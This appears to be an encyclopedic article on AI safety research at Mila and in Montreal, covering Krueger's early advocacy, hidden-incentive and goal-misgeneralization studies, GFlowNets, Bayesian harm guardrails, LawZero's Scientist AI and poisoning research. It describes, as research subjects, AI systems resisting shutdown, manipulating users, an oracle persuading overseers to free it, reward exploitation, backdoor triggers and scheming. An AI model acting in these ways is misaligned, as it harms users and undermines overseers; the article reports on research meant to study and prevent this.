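# The AI safety and alignment research community at Mila and in Montreal

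## How AI safety research began at Mila, 2013 to 2020

Mila is Quebec's artificial intelligence research institute, in Montreal. Its professors and students, from Université de Montréal, McGill University and other universities, form one of the largest academic groups in the world working on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. The institute was smaller in 2017, when people still wrote its name as MILA, for Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. The US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017) described it that year as a research group at Université de Montréal led by seven professors, with five associate members, including Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill. The best known of the seven professors was Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning.

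AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, from a chatbot's bad advice to humans losing control of machines more capable than themselves. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and concern about it first brought the subject to Mila. David Krueger, a former Mila student who is now a professor there, told the Canadian Parliament's ethics committee that companies try to instil particular goals in their systems but know how to do this only approximately. If a system were superintelligent, meaning much smarter than people in all areas, he said, even a small error might lead it to take the resources people need to survive and use them for its own goals.

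### The lab email debate

Krueger was worried about extinction before he knew any deep learning. As an undergraduate, he thought human-level AI was probably a century away. In late 2012 he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on neural networks, saw that the method worked, and shortened his estimate to a couple of decades. He started a master's degree at Université de Montréal in 2013. His Mila profile says he worked with Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville as a graduate student.

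Krueger expected to find that the experts in Montreal had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not thought about it. He says that they mostly had not thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth" and that anything later was hard to predict, and the others at the table looked at him as if he were crazy. He testified to Parliament that for most of his time in the field, extinction was a taboo topic and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

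The serious argument about AI risk began after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that AI could far surpass human intelligence and would then probably wipe people out. The press repeated a simplified version, which annoyed most AI researchers. Bengio played the concern down in an interview on Radio-Canada. He then posted the interview to the lab's mailing list, along with an article criticizing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies.

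Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He thought the research priorities published with the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support, and he wanted researchers to refocus on these problems rather than simply do more work on them. He considered political change an even bigger priority, because for many companies and countries the immediate benefits of stronger AI would outweigh a long-term risk. He thought public awareness was worth some distortion in the newspapers.

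Krueger also made a technical argument, that a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't complete the task once it is off. Researchers call a system without this tendency "corrigible", and he reminded the list that nobody had yet worked out how to build one. He granted in a footnote that no one had proved an AI would seek power and survival by default.

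The thread had 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers Bengio attributing the worry to people reading too much science fiction, and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. The whale example shows that brain size alone is not enough for superintelligence, but it leaves open whether people could build something superintelligent.

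This account is one participant's recollection from more than a decade later, and he believes that events have proved him right. He quotes his own opening email at length but only paraphrases a few of Bengio's remarks, so Bengio's case may well have been better than it now sounds. The claim that Bengio was sceptical at the time is easier to trust, because a commenter in a 2017 online discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, also recalled him as "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" at a conference three years earlier.

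### The 2017 grant

In July 2017, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) announced a grant of $2.4 million over four years for technical research at MILA on potential risks from advanced AI. Bengio and his co-investigators at Université de Montréal received $1.6 million, or $400,000 a year, which Bengio said was the most he could use productively on safety. Pineau and Precup at McGill received $800,000, or $200,000 a year, an amount also based on their own estimate.

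Open Philanthropy cared at least as much about adding researchers who understood both machine learning and the risks of AI as it did about the research itself. Its advisers believed that many of the most talented people in the field passed through Bengio's lab on their way to other universities or to industry. Open Philanthropy therefore let Bengio depart from the projects he had proposed, and it particularly wanted his students to be free to try their own ideas and discuss them with safety researchers elsewhere.

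Some of the technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan. Open Philanthropy was not especially troubled, because it expected researchers in a new field to disagree about what is promising. It said it would think the grant worthwhile even if Bengio did exactly what he had proposed. It planned to review the grant in 2020 and would probably not renew it if half or more of the money had gone to directions it found unpromising. It also planned to talk with Bengio after six months and then every year, and to publish notes when a conversation warranted them.

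Krueger probably played a part in this, but there is little documentation. One person in the online discussion had heard a rumour that he was among the main people pushing safety at the lab. Another confirmed it, adding that Krueger ran AI safety meetups at MILA and had played a significant role in getting Bengio more interested. The commenter who remembered Bengio as dismissive instead credited that year's Future of Life Institute conference, though both accounts could be right. Open Philanthropy wrote that it spoke with Bengio and "several of his students" beforehand, but its page does not name Krueger.

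### Hidden incentives

Krueger's research in these years addressed a smaller and more tractable problem than extinction. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied how a learning system might come to manipulate its users without being asked to. Tegan Maharaj was at Mila and Polytechnique Montréal, and Krueger and Jan Leike had begun the work at the AI company DeepMind.

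"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" gives the example of a system that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users. Its choices may shift people's interests towards articles whose clicks are easy to predict, or drive away the people it keeps getting wrong. The paper calls this second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that the algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives next. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm causes fewer collisions. In the news example it is a kind of cheating, but it raises the score just as better predictions would.

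To explain why ordinary recommenders don't do this all the time, the paper distinguishes between incentives that are present and incentives that are hidden. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden if the learner would still not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had. A recommender that learns from one click at a time gets no credit for making tomorrow's users more predictable, so that incentive is present but hidden. Krueger and colleagues worried that an engineer could accidentally reveal it by changing the training method, even without changing the objective.

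The change they tested was population-based training, a widely used way of tuning models. Many copies of a learner train side by side. Every few steps, an outer loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner may still be short-sighted, but the outer loop compares scores that include the effects of the learners' earlier actions.

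To see whether this mattered, they built two tests simple enough to make a revealed incentive obvious. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying on the next step. Guessing that high adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error on the next step.

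The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the agent did in the previous round, it scores half a point more by defecting than by cooperating. Yet an agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, while one that always defects averages −½. The experimenters set the agent to count only the current round's score, so the correct behaviour is to defect. Cooperation is a failure here because it means the agent has learned to give up points now to improve its future circumstances.

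Learners passed both tests almost every time without the outer loop but often failed with it, especially when the population was large (the experiments used up to 1,000 learners) and the outer loop ran frequently.

Failures appeared even when the outer loop acted after every step and so could compare agents only on their scores for that step. The appendix explains how, using an example in which five agents are all cooperating and scoring 0. One switches to defection and scores ½, and the outer loop copies it over a neighbour. On the next round, the neighbour scores ½ because its previous move was cooperative, while the original defector drops to −½ because its previous move was a defection. The original defector now has the lowest score of the five, so the outer loop overwrites it with a copy of the neighbour. The defectors keep replacing one another, and the cooperators survive.

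The paper's abstract says that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also sometimes fails, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence against population-based training. Agents did settle into cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but the experimenters had started each agent with an invented memory of a defection that went badly, and had fixed the opening state. Without these conditions, the agents always learned to defect.

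Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. A learner that improves one copy moves on before the benefit arrives, so another learner collects it. In the two tests, context swapping reduced the bad behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in a population of ten with an outer-loop step every round, where agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

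The third experiment simulated a simple news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always raised that user type's interest in the topic, a crude way to model the finding that repetition makes claims more believable. Users who liked what they saw also came back more often. The team ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. Greater accuracy alone does not explain the extra drift, because above 60% accuracy, recommenders from population-based training caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it, though below 60% they caused less.

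Context swapping did not help here. The researchers had not expected it to, since the copies of the news service grow apart and the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. This explanation is reasonable, but the remedy still worked only in the two artificial tests and failed in the setting closest to a real product.

The simulation also cannot show how much real recommenders manipulate their users. Its designers wrote the drift into the rules, called the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", and found that the pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than its interests did. The experiments support a narrower claim, useful to engineers, that two systems with the same objective can differ in whether they exploit their influence over people purely because of how they were trained.

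Other researchers soon worked on the same problem by studying users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then penalised changes outside a range they defined as safe, based for instance on how preferences would have moved without the system's interference. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), which cites the Montreal paper, objects to blocking such changes altogether because people often consent to having their tastes changed. It proposes that recommenders learn what users want their preferences to become. Krueger and colleagues had also allowed for some changes in preferences. They wanted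 to remove the incentive to change people's minds without creating an incentive to keep them unchanged, since that would also rule out persuasion by a good argument.

In November 2023, Krueger returned to the prisoner's dilemma with *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post that applies it to large language models. By then the broader worry was that a model that gives up reward now to influence its future might also seek power or deceive the people it talks to.

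### The 2018 unconference

The paper's acknowledgements thank the safety teams at DeepMind and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a few individual readers. Much of the expert feedback for a student working on safety in Montreal came from England. The acknowledgements do not mention the Open Philanthropy grant.

In December 2018, Montreal hosted NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Orpheus Lummis, who later founded the Montreal nonprofit HΩ, and Vaughn DiMarco organised an AI Safety Unconference alongside it. An unconference is an event where participants supply most of the programme. They wanted to bring together AI researchers with and without a background in safety to talk about alignment.

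The event was cheap. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is connected with the effective altruism movement, lists a grant of CAD 6,000 (about US$4,500) for it in *November 2018* (2018). This was the full amount Lummis had requested, but the grant was conditional because the organisers were still deciding, days before the conference, whether to go ahead. They went ahead, and the fund's *April 2019* (2019) write-up reports positive testimonials and that Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, was happy with the grant overall. It gives no attendance figure. Adam Gleave, a safety researcher who attended one of the first two editions, particularly liked the small discussion groups.

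The same write-up covers a second application from Lummis, this one for self-study. Lummis planned, among other things, to take part in "David Krueger's AI safety reading group at Mila". Habryka was less sure of this grant than of any other he recommended that round, and backed it partly because he was keen to see an alignment community grow in Montreal.

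## GFlowNets, probabilistic inference and LawZero, 2021 to 2026

A second line of safety research at Mila grew out of drug design. Chemists often test candidate molecules in large batches, which they choose with the help of a computer model that makes only rough predictions. If every molecule in a batch closely resembles the one with the highest predicted score, a single prediction error can waste the whole batch, so chemists want candidates that are both good and varied.

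Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as possible, tends to settle on a few similar answers. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) proposed an alternative, the generative flow network or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each object with probability proportional to that object's reward. Emmanuel Bengio, of Mila and McGill, was the first author, and his co-authors were Moksh Jain, Maksym Korablyov, Doina Precup and Yoshua Bengio. Precup and Yoshua Bengio had both received money from the 2017 safety grant, but the outside funders thanked in the paper are Samsung, CIFAR and IBM.

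### Sampling in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet builds an object one piece at a time. For example, an object might be a pair of beads, each red or blue, whose order doesn't matter. The reward is 1 for two reds, 2 for a mixed pair and 7 for two blues. The rewards total 10, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet makes two reds 10% of the time, a mixed pair 20% and two blues 70%. A system that only maximises reward makes two blues every time.

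The mixed pair can be built in two ways, red first or blue first. A method that treats each route as a separate object counts the mixed pair twice, so it makes that pair 4 times in 12 instead of 2 times in 10. With molecules the error can be enormous, because the number of routes can grow exponentially with size. The method would then make large molecules far more often than small ones, whatever their rewards.

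Emmanuel Bengio's team solved this by treating the construction process as a network of pipes. Ten units of water enter at the start, and each finished object drains an amount equal to its reward. At every stage in between, inflow equals outflow. If the mixed pair gets one of its two units by each route, 2 units must pass through the stage "one red bead" and 8 through "one blue bead". The GFlowNet chooses each bead in proportion to the flow, so it starts with blue 8 times in 10. After a blue it adds a red 1 time in 8, and after a red it adds each colour half the time. The mixed pair therefore appears with probability 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.2, which matches its 2 units of reward out of 10.

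In a real problem there are too many stages to list, so a neural network has to estimate the flows. The 2021 training method compared inflow with outflow at each stage, and information about the final reward travelled back slowly through a long construction. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, replaced this with one check on a whole path:

Z × P_F(s₁ | s₀) × … × P_F(sₙ | sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(s₀ | s₁) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁ | sₙ)

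Here s₀ is the empty starting state, s₁ to sₙ are the states after each of the n steps, and sₙ is the finished object x. R(x) is its reward, and Z is the total reward of all possible objects. P_F(s₁ | s₀) is the forward probability, the chance of moving to s₁ from s₀. P_B(s₀ | s₁) is the backward probability, the chance that an object now at s₁ came from s₀.

On the path from nothing to one blue bead to the mixed pair, the left side is 10 × 8/10 × 1/8 = 1. The right side is 2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1, because the reward is 2, a single blue bead can only have come from the empty state, and half of the mixed pair's flow came through blue. Training adjusts the network's estimates of Z, P_F and P_B to shrink the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Whitammer, Emmanuel Bengio, Jain, Chen Sun and Yoshua Bengio, all of Mila, proved that if the sides match on every path, the network samples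 exactly in proportion to reward. Salem Lahlou, Tristan Deleu, Edward Hu and Mo Tiwari had joined the two Bengios on another sequel, *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), which introduced a similar check on single steps.

In the 2021 molecule experiment, a separate network scored each candidate by how strongly it should bind to a target protein. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 distinct chemical scaffolds scoring above 8, while MARS, an established sampling method for molecules, found fewer than 100. The GFlowNet's top 1,000 molecules were also more varied, with an average similarity of 0.44 (1 means identical), compared with 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All the scores came from software, not laboratory tests.

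### From molecules to explanations

The object can also be a theory. By Bayes' rule, a theory's posterior probability is proportional to its probability before the evidence, multiplied by how well it predicted the evidence. This product is often easy to compute for one theory, but turning it into a probability requires dividing by the sum over all theories, and there may be far too many to add up. A GFlowNet that uses the product as its reward avoids the sum and samples theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If the three bead pairs were theories, a reward maximiser would keep only the third, despite the 30% chance that it is wrong.

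Training a network once so that it can quickly draw samples of this kind is a form of amortised inference. Deleu and others used GFlowNets in 2022 to sample possible diagrams of cause and effect. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to text. The team included Eric Elmoznino, Guillaume Lajoie, Whitammer and Yoshua Bengio at Mila, and Younesse Kaddar, an intern from Oxford. They wanted a language model to find the reasoning that links a question to its answer. A model can easily score a proposed chain of reasoning by calculating the probability of the question, chain and answer together. Sampling good chains is harder because the model writes from left to right and must choose the early steps before it reaches the answer.

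In one of their experiments, the team trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to add and subtract using a calculator that could handle only two numbers at once, so the model had to plan the steps. Training used 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers only, all with three or four numbers. The table shows accuracy on new problems, including longer ones.

| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
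|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO found sequences that scored well but did not use the calculator properly. The scoring model could not separate good reasoning from bad, and PPO exploited its errors. The GFlowNet spread its samples over many chains and was less affected. The gap is large, though GPT-J was a small model and the task was simple. Hu and colleagues also note that their method improves how a model uses its knowledge but does not change the knowledge itself. If a model has learned something false, faithful sampling will reproduce it.

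It is debatable how much of this success is due to GFlowNets in particular. When there is only one route to each object, as with text written from left to right, GFlowNet training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices varied. Whitammer and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both say so. For molecules, the defence of GFlowNets is that each molecule can be reached by many routes, so the older methods make the double-counting error. For text, the defence has to be that sampling in proportion to reward is the right target, whatever the algorithm is called. The comparison with PPO supports that defence but doesn't show that GFlowNets beat reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus.

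Unstable training is a more practical objection. Trajectory balance needs an estimate of Z, and a network learning Z from scratch can destabilize the much larger language model alongside it. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier method that learned Z separately for each prompt. In 55 of its 421 training steps, the gradients, which determine how far each parameter moves, grew to more than a million. When the team replaced the learned Z with random numbers, average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%, so the learned value was contributing nothing. Their own method estimates Z from the group of answers that training already generates for each prompt, and it worked on models of up to 235 billion parameters. They note that their mathematics describes the correct end point but does not guarantee that training reaches it.

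In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) removed Z altogether by comparing outputs in pairs. Two blue beads should be seven times as common as two reds, whatever the total. They applied the method to red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Sampling yielded more varied test cases, which developers can use to make models safer. Both fixes came from outside Montreal, the first from Microsoft Research and the second from KAIST and Naver AI Lab in South Korea.

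### Judging an action by the worst plausible theory

Before an AI acts, a system that can sample many theories can check what each one predicts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out what to do when the theories disagree. They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a theory that fits the evidence, one of whom is right. A vote goes wrong if that person is in the minority. It is safer to act on the most pessimistic forecast, leaving out members whose theories are too implausible.

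Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 0.001 chance of harm from some action, while another has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 0.5 chance. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.05, while the cautious estimate is 0.5. A guardrail that blocks anything above 0.1 would allow the action if it used the average, but block it if it used the cautious estimate.

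The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. In the example, it keeps the second theory as long as α is at most 0.1. Let p be the true theory's probability before any evidence, and δ the chance of failure that the user will tolerate. The paper's main result is that if α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate (the highest among the theories kept) is at least as high as the true chance of harm at all times and for every action.

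The proof relies on the fact that real-world evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never drops below δ × p. That is more than α, and the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always stays on the list. The highest estimate on the list is therefore at least as high as the true theory's.

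This result depends on several assumptions. The theories must form a list, possibly an infinite one, and the true theory must be on it with a probability above zero. The guardrail must have the exact posterior. Each theory must also assign a probability to harm, so somebody has to supply a definition of harm or data about it. The observations need not be independent of one another, but if they are, the guardrail can use a simpler rule and act on the theory with the largest product of probability and harm estimate. In the example the products are 0.0009 and 0.05, so this rule also selects the second theory. But it is guaranteed to be cautious enough only after some unknown amount of data.

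Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten levers. Ten yes-or-no features describe each lever, and a hidden rule determines which features produce a payout. The player wants high payouts, but a payout above a set limit blows up the machine and ends the game, which otherwise lasts up to 25 turns. There are 1,024 possible rules, few enough for exact calculation. Over 10,000 games at each setting, guardrails with α near 0 blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, they blocked very little and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the cautious guardrail performed sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than one that used the plain average.

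The bound helps explain this disappointing result for the cautious rule. All 1,024 theories are initially equally likely, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. At that level, theories that almost nobody would take seriously can influence the guardrail. A more realistic set of theories would be far larger, making the problem correspondingly worse. The paper lists excessive caution first among its open problems, followed by the difficulty of estimating posteriors, for which it suggests amortised inference.

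*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every possible agent safe or unsafe always mislabels at least one. The harm bound doesn't conflict with this proof, because it covers one action at a time, allows some chance of failure and lets the guardrail refuse. The proof is more worrying if the agent proposing the actions has learned to look for the guardrail's mistakes, which Bengio and colleagues list as a problem they haven't solved.

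### LawZero and Scientist AI

The 2024 paper takes an approach called guaranteed safe AI, in which researchers seek mathematical assurances about a system before anyone deploys it. A Montreal seminar series has the same theme. LawZero, a nonprofit launched in Montreal in June 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, has taken the approach furthest locally. Many of its people are also at Mila, including Matt MacDermott, Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner, who worked on the harm bound with Yoshua Bengio and list both affiliations.

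LawZero's main proposal is Scientist AI, which Bengio set out in 2025 with Fornasiere, Greiner, MacDermott, Joumana Ghosn, Adam Oberman, Oliver Richardson and others. They worry that current training methods give AI systems goals that nobody chose. Models learn to imitate human text and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people like. Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without having goals for what happens next. It could help with research or serve as a guardrail for a separate AI that does act.

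LawZero announced a formal safety case on 2 July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). Ten of its sixteen authors list LawZero as an affiliation. Three of those ten also list Mila, and Oberman is at McGill. Most of the rest work at Arb Research, and Michael Cohen is at Berkeley. The acknowledgements list ten supporters, including the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures, the UK research agency ARIA, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). They don't give amounts or separate LawZero's donors from those of individual authors.

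In this design, software would first rewrite ordinary text in the training data as a record of who said what. A flat-earth website, for example, would become evidence that somebody claimed the Earth is flat. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as direct facts. The predictor would then have to infer why people made their claims, with the truth or falsity of each claim as one possible explanation. A second network, the Explainer, would generate statements relevant to a question, and the predictor would estimate the probability of each.

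The Explainer is an amortised sampler, and Bengio and colleagues cite the work of Hu's team as a precedent. They also cite Deleu's GFlowNet for causal diagrams as an early attempt to approximate such a posterior. But the safety case allows any training objective that reaches its minimum only at the correct posterior, so it does not depend on GFlowNets.

The new guardrail also replaces the rule of trusting the worst plausible theory with the predictor's overall estimate, which averages over explanations. It measures how much an action would raise the odds of harm compared with doing nothing. This test can still be strict. If doing nothing carried a risk of 0.001, the action in the two-theory example would raise the odds more than fifty-fold, even though its average risk is about 0.05.

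### Can a predictor stay free of goals?

People have long proposed building an AI that only answers questions, and the usual objection is that its answers would still affect the world. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers a question-answering system that has the goal of escaping and could persuade its supervisors to release it. Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor should never acquire such a goal, because it would train on a fixed dataset and its training would not reward it for the effects of its answers. This also explains how LawZero can object to reinforcement learning and still draw on GFlowNets, since rewarding a model for explaining existing evidence is different from rewarding it for changing the future.

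They express this idea mathematically as a requirement that training treat equally likely futures alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down at random, and the published predictions slightly influence each move. A predictor that treated up and down alike could not steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer towards −5 in the same way. It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete.

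Training might also produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The safety case puts a limit on this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose the predictors that random starting settings could produce are grouped into narrow bands by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be directly computed in practice. The theorem follows in a few lines if C is assumed to be finite, so the main question is whether both numbers are small.

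They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. But a neural network's mistakes are often related. One blind spot about manipulative language could produce thousands of matching errors without the network planning them. They call the independence assumption a heuristic and do not use it in the theorem. They also concede that dangerous predictors could be much more common if training penalized harmful errors only slightly.

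The predictor's accuracy is equally uncertain. Bengio and colleagues prove that overconfident answers become rare with enough computation, but the proof assumes that the predictor approaches the correct posterior on the questions people ask, which is itself in doubt. In practice, they propose leaving safety margins and withholding predictions when the error may be large. Even a perfect posterior could miss a danger that the data barely reveal. A network might also contain knowledge that it never expresses in words, a problem they say they have only partly solved.

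The Scientist AI proposal is a design that specifies what the data-rewriting software must achieve but does not include the software. The plan is not to start from an existing language model, because the predictor would inherit that model's imitation of people. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. Krueger goes further and doubts that alignment research of any kind will be enough.

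## Professors, hires and safety projects at Mila, 2021 to 2026

Krueger left Montreal in 2021 to run a research group at the University of Cambridge. There he continued to study the question behind his work on hidden incentives, which was how a system can do well in training and still learn the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco, Krueger and others, gave the best-known example. The team trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still played well, but it had learned to reach the end rather than to collect the coin.

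In 2023 Krueger turned to politics. He later told the Canadian Parliament's ethics committee that he had initiated that year's one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had argued against Krueger on the lab's mailing list nine years earlier. Krueger was also a research director on the founding team of the British government's AI taskforce, which became the UK AI Safety Institute. According to Mattila's interview with him, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, he left in early 2024 after six months.

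Later in 2024 Krueger returned to Université de Montréal and Mila as an assistant professor. IVADO, a Montreal-based consortium that funds AI research across Quebec universities, lists him among the professors it has supported since that year. According to IVADO's *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025), its professorships began in 2016 and a federal research fund is paying for a new cohort of more than 40. The professorships are open to fields other than safety, and the same list includes political scientists, clinicians and a professor of visual arts education.

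Krueger gained a second source of support in October 2025, when CIFAR's *Advancing AI research in Canada* (2025) named him a new Canada CIFAR AI Chair. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, awards these federally funded research positions to professors at Mila and two other institutes. Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* says his work aims to reduce the risk of human extinction, a subject he remembers as taboo when he was a student.

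Mila as a whole also received more safety funding from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $2 million over two years. That is $1 million a year, up from $600,000 under the 2017 grant.

### Research from Krueger's group

The coin experiment did not show how to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, Krueger and others, proposes changing the training objective. One of its test environments is a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the same corner.

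Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000, and finding it earns 1 point. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.999 points, while one that looks for the cheese averages 1. Ordinary training maximises the average, but never perfectly. With an error tolerance of 0.01, it may produce either mouse.

The alternative is to minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the score the mouse gets there. The corner-runner has a regret of 1 in the thousandth maze, while the cheese-seeker's regret is 0 everywhere, so a tolerance of 0.01 now rules out the corner-runner. Some mazes may be impossible, and since every mouse scores 0 in those, all mice would look equally bad if judged by their worst raw score. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible score in an impossible maze is also 0, so every mouse has a regret of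 0 there.

The paper proves more generally that training that comes close to the best average can produce an agent with the wrong goal, but training that comes close to the smallest worst-case regret cannot. Nobody can check every maze, so the researchers used existing methods that search for mazes where the agent's regret seems high and train on those more often. Agents trained this way were more likely to pursue the intended goal than agents trained on randomly chosen mazes, though the methods didn't always find the policy that the theory calls for. The approach also needs a designer who can generate situations that reveal a wrong goal and score them correctly, which is easy in the cheese mazes and much harder for a system that advises a government.

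Krueger also co-wrote *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, a 2025 paper by Minseon Kim and colleagues. Developers often fine-tune a language model, meaning that they train it further on their own data, and afterwards it refuses fewer harmful requests even when the new data are harmless. Kim and colleagues tested models from the Llama family on three common instruction datasets and concluded that careless training settings often caused this problem, which many researchers had thought unavoidable. Choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful.

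They also tried keeping a running average of the model's parameters during fine-tuning, so that the model drifts less from the original. This preserved refusals better than existing methods that need extra safety data. The 16% and 5% come from matching keywords in the responses, a crude way to tell a refusal from a harmful answer, but the improvement is still large and requires almost nothing extra from a developer.

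Deliberate sabotage of training data is harder to fix. PoisonBench, a paper listed on Mila's *David Scott Krueger* page, examines attacks on preference learning, in which a model learns from examples of which answers people prefer. An attacker who adds altered examples can make the model insert hidden content or biases while otherwise behaving normally. The team tested two types of attack in eight scenarios on 21 widely used models. Larger models were not inherently more resistant, and the attacks' effect rose predictably with the share of poisoned examples. Some of the bad behaviour also appeared in response to triggers that were not in the poisoned data, so a developer who tested only the original trigger could miss others.

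### The wider faculty

Krueger is one of about a dozen professors in IVADO's research programme on safety and alignment. IVADO's *AI safety and alignment* divides the work into three areas. The first is finding and reducing bias and unsafe behaviour in language models, including web agents, which are models that operate websites for a user. The second is interpretability, or explaining why a model produces its outputs. The third is getting good behaviour from systems in which several agents interact with each other or with people.

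These are some of the projects:

| Project | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Biases in language models | Gauthier Gidel, Aaron Courville |
| Vulnerabilities in web agents | Gidel, Courville, Chris Pal, Siva Reddy |
| Robust autonomous agents | Courville, Pal |
| Whether models' explanations of themselves are faithful | Sarath Chandar, Foutse Khomh, Pal |
| Generating symbolic models, which are easier to interpret | Christian Gagné, Dhanya Sridhar, Yoshua Bengio |
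| Efficient posterior inference | Siamak Ravanbakhsh, Bengio |
| Robust learning among several agents | Audrey Durand, Sridhar, Courville |
| Instruments for interpretability | Tegan Maharaj |
| Graph-based reasoning for safer systems | Reihaneh Rabbany |
| Replicating AI "scheming" | Krueger |

Scheming means that a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Of the programme's twelve projects, only Krueger's has a title that refers to anything like this. IVADO mentions the risk of catastrophic harm and of agents that deceive people, but most of the projects concern faults that users can already encounter. The work on posterior inference continues the research that produced GFlowNets.

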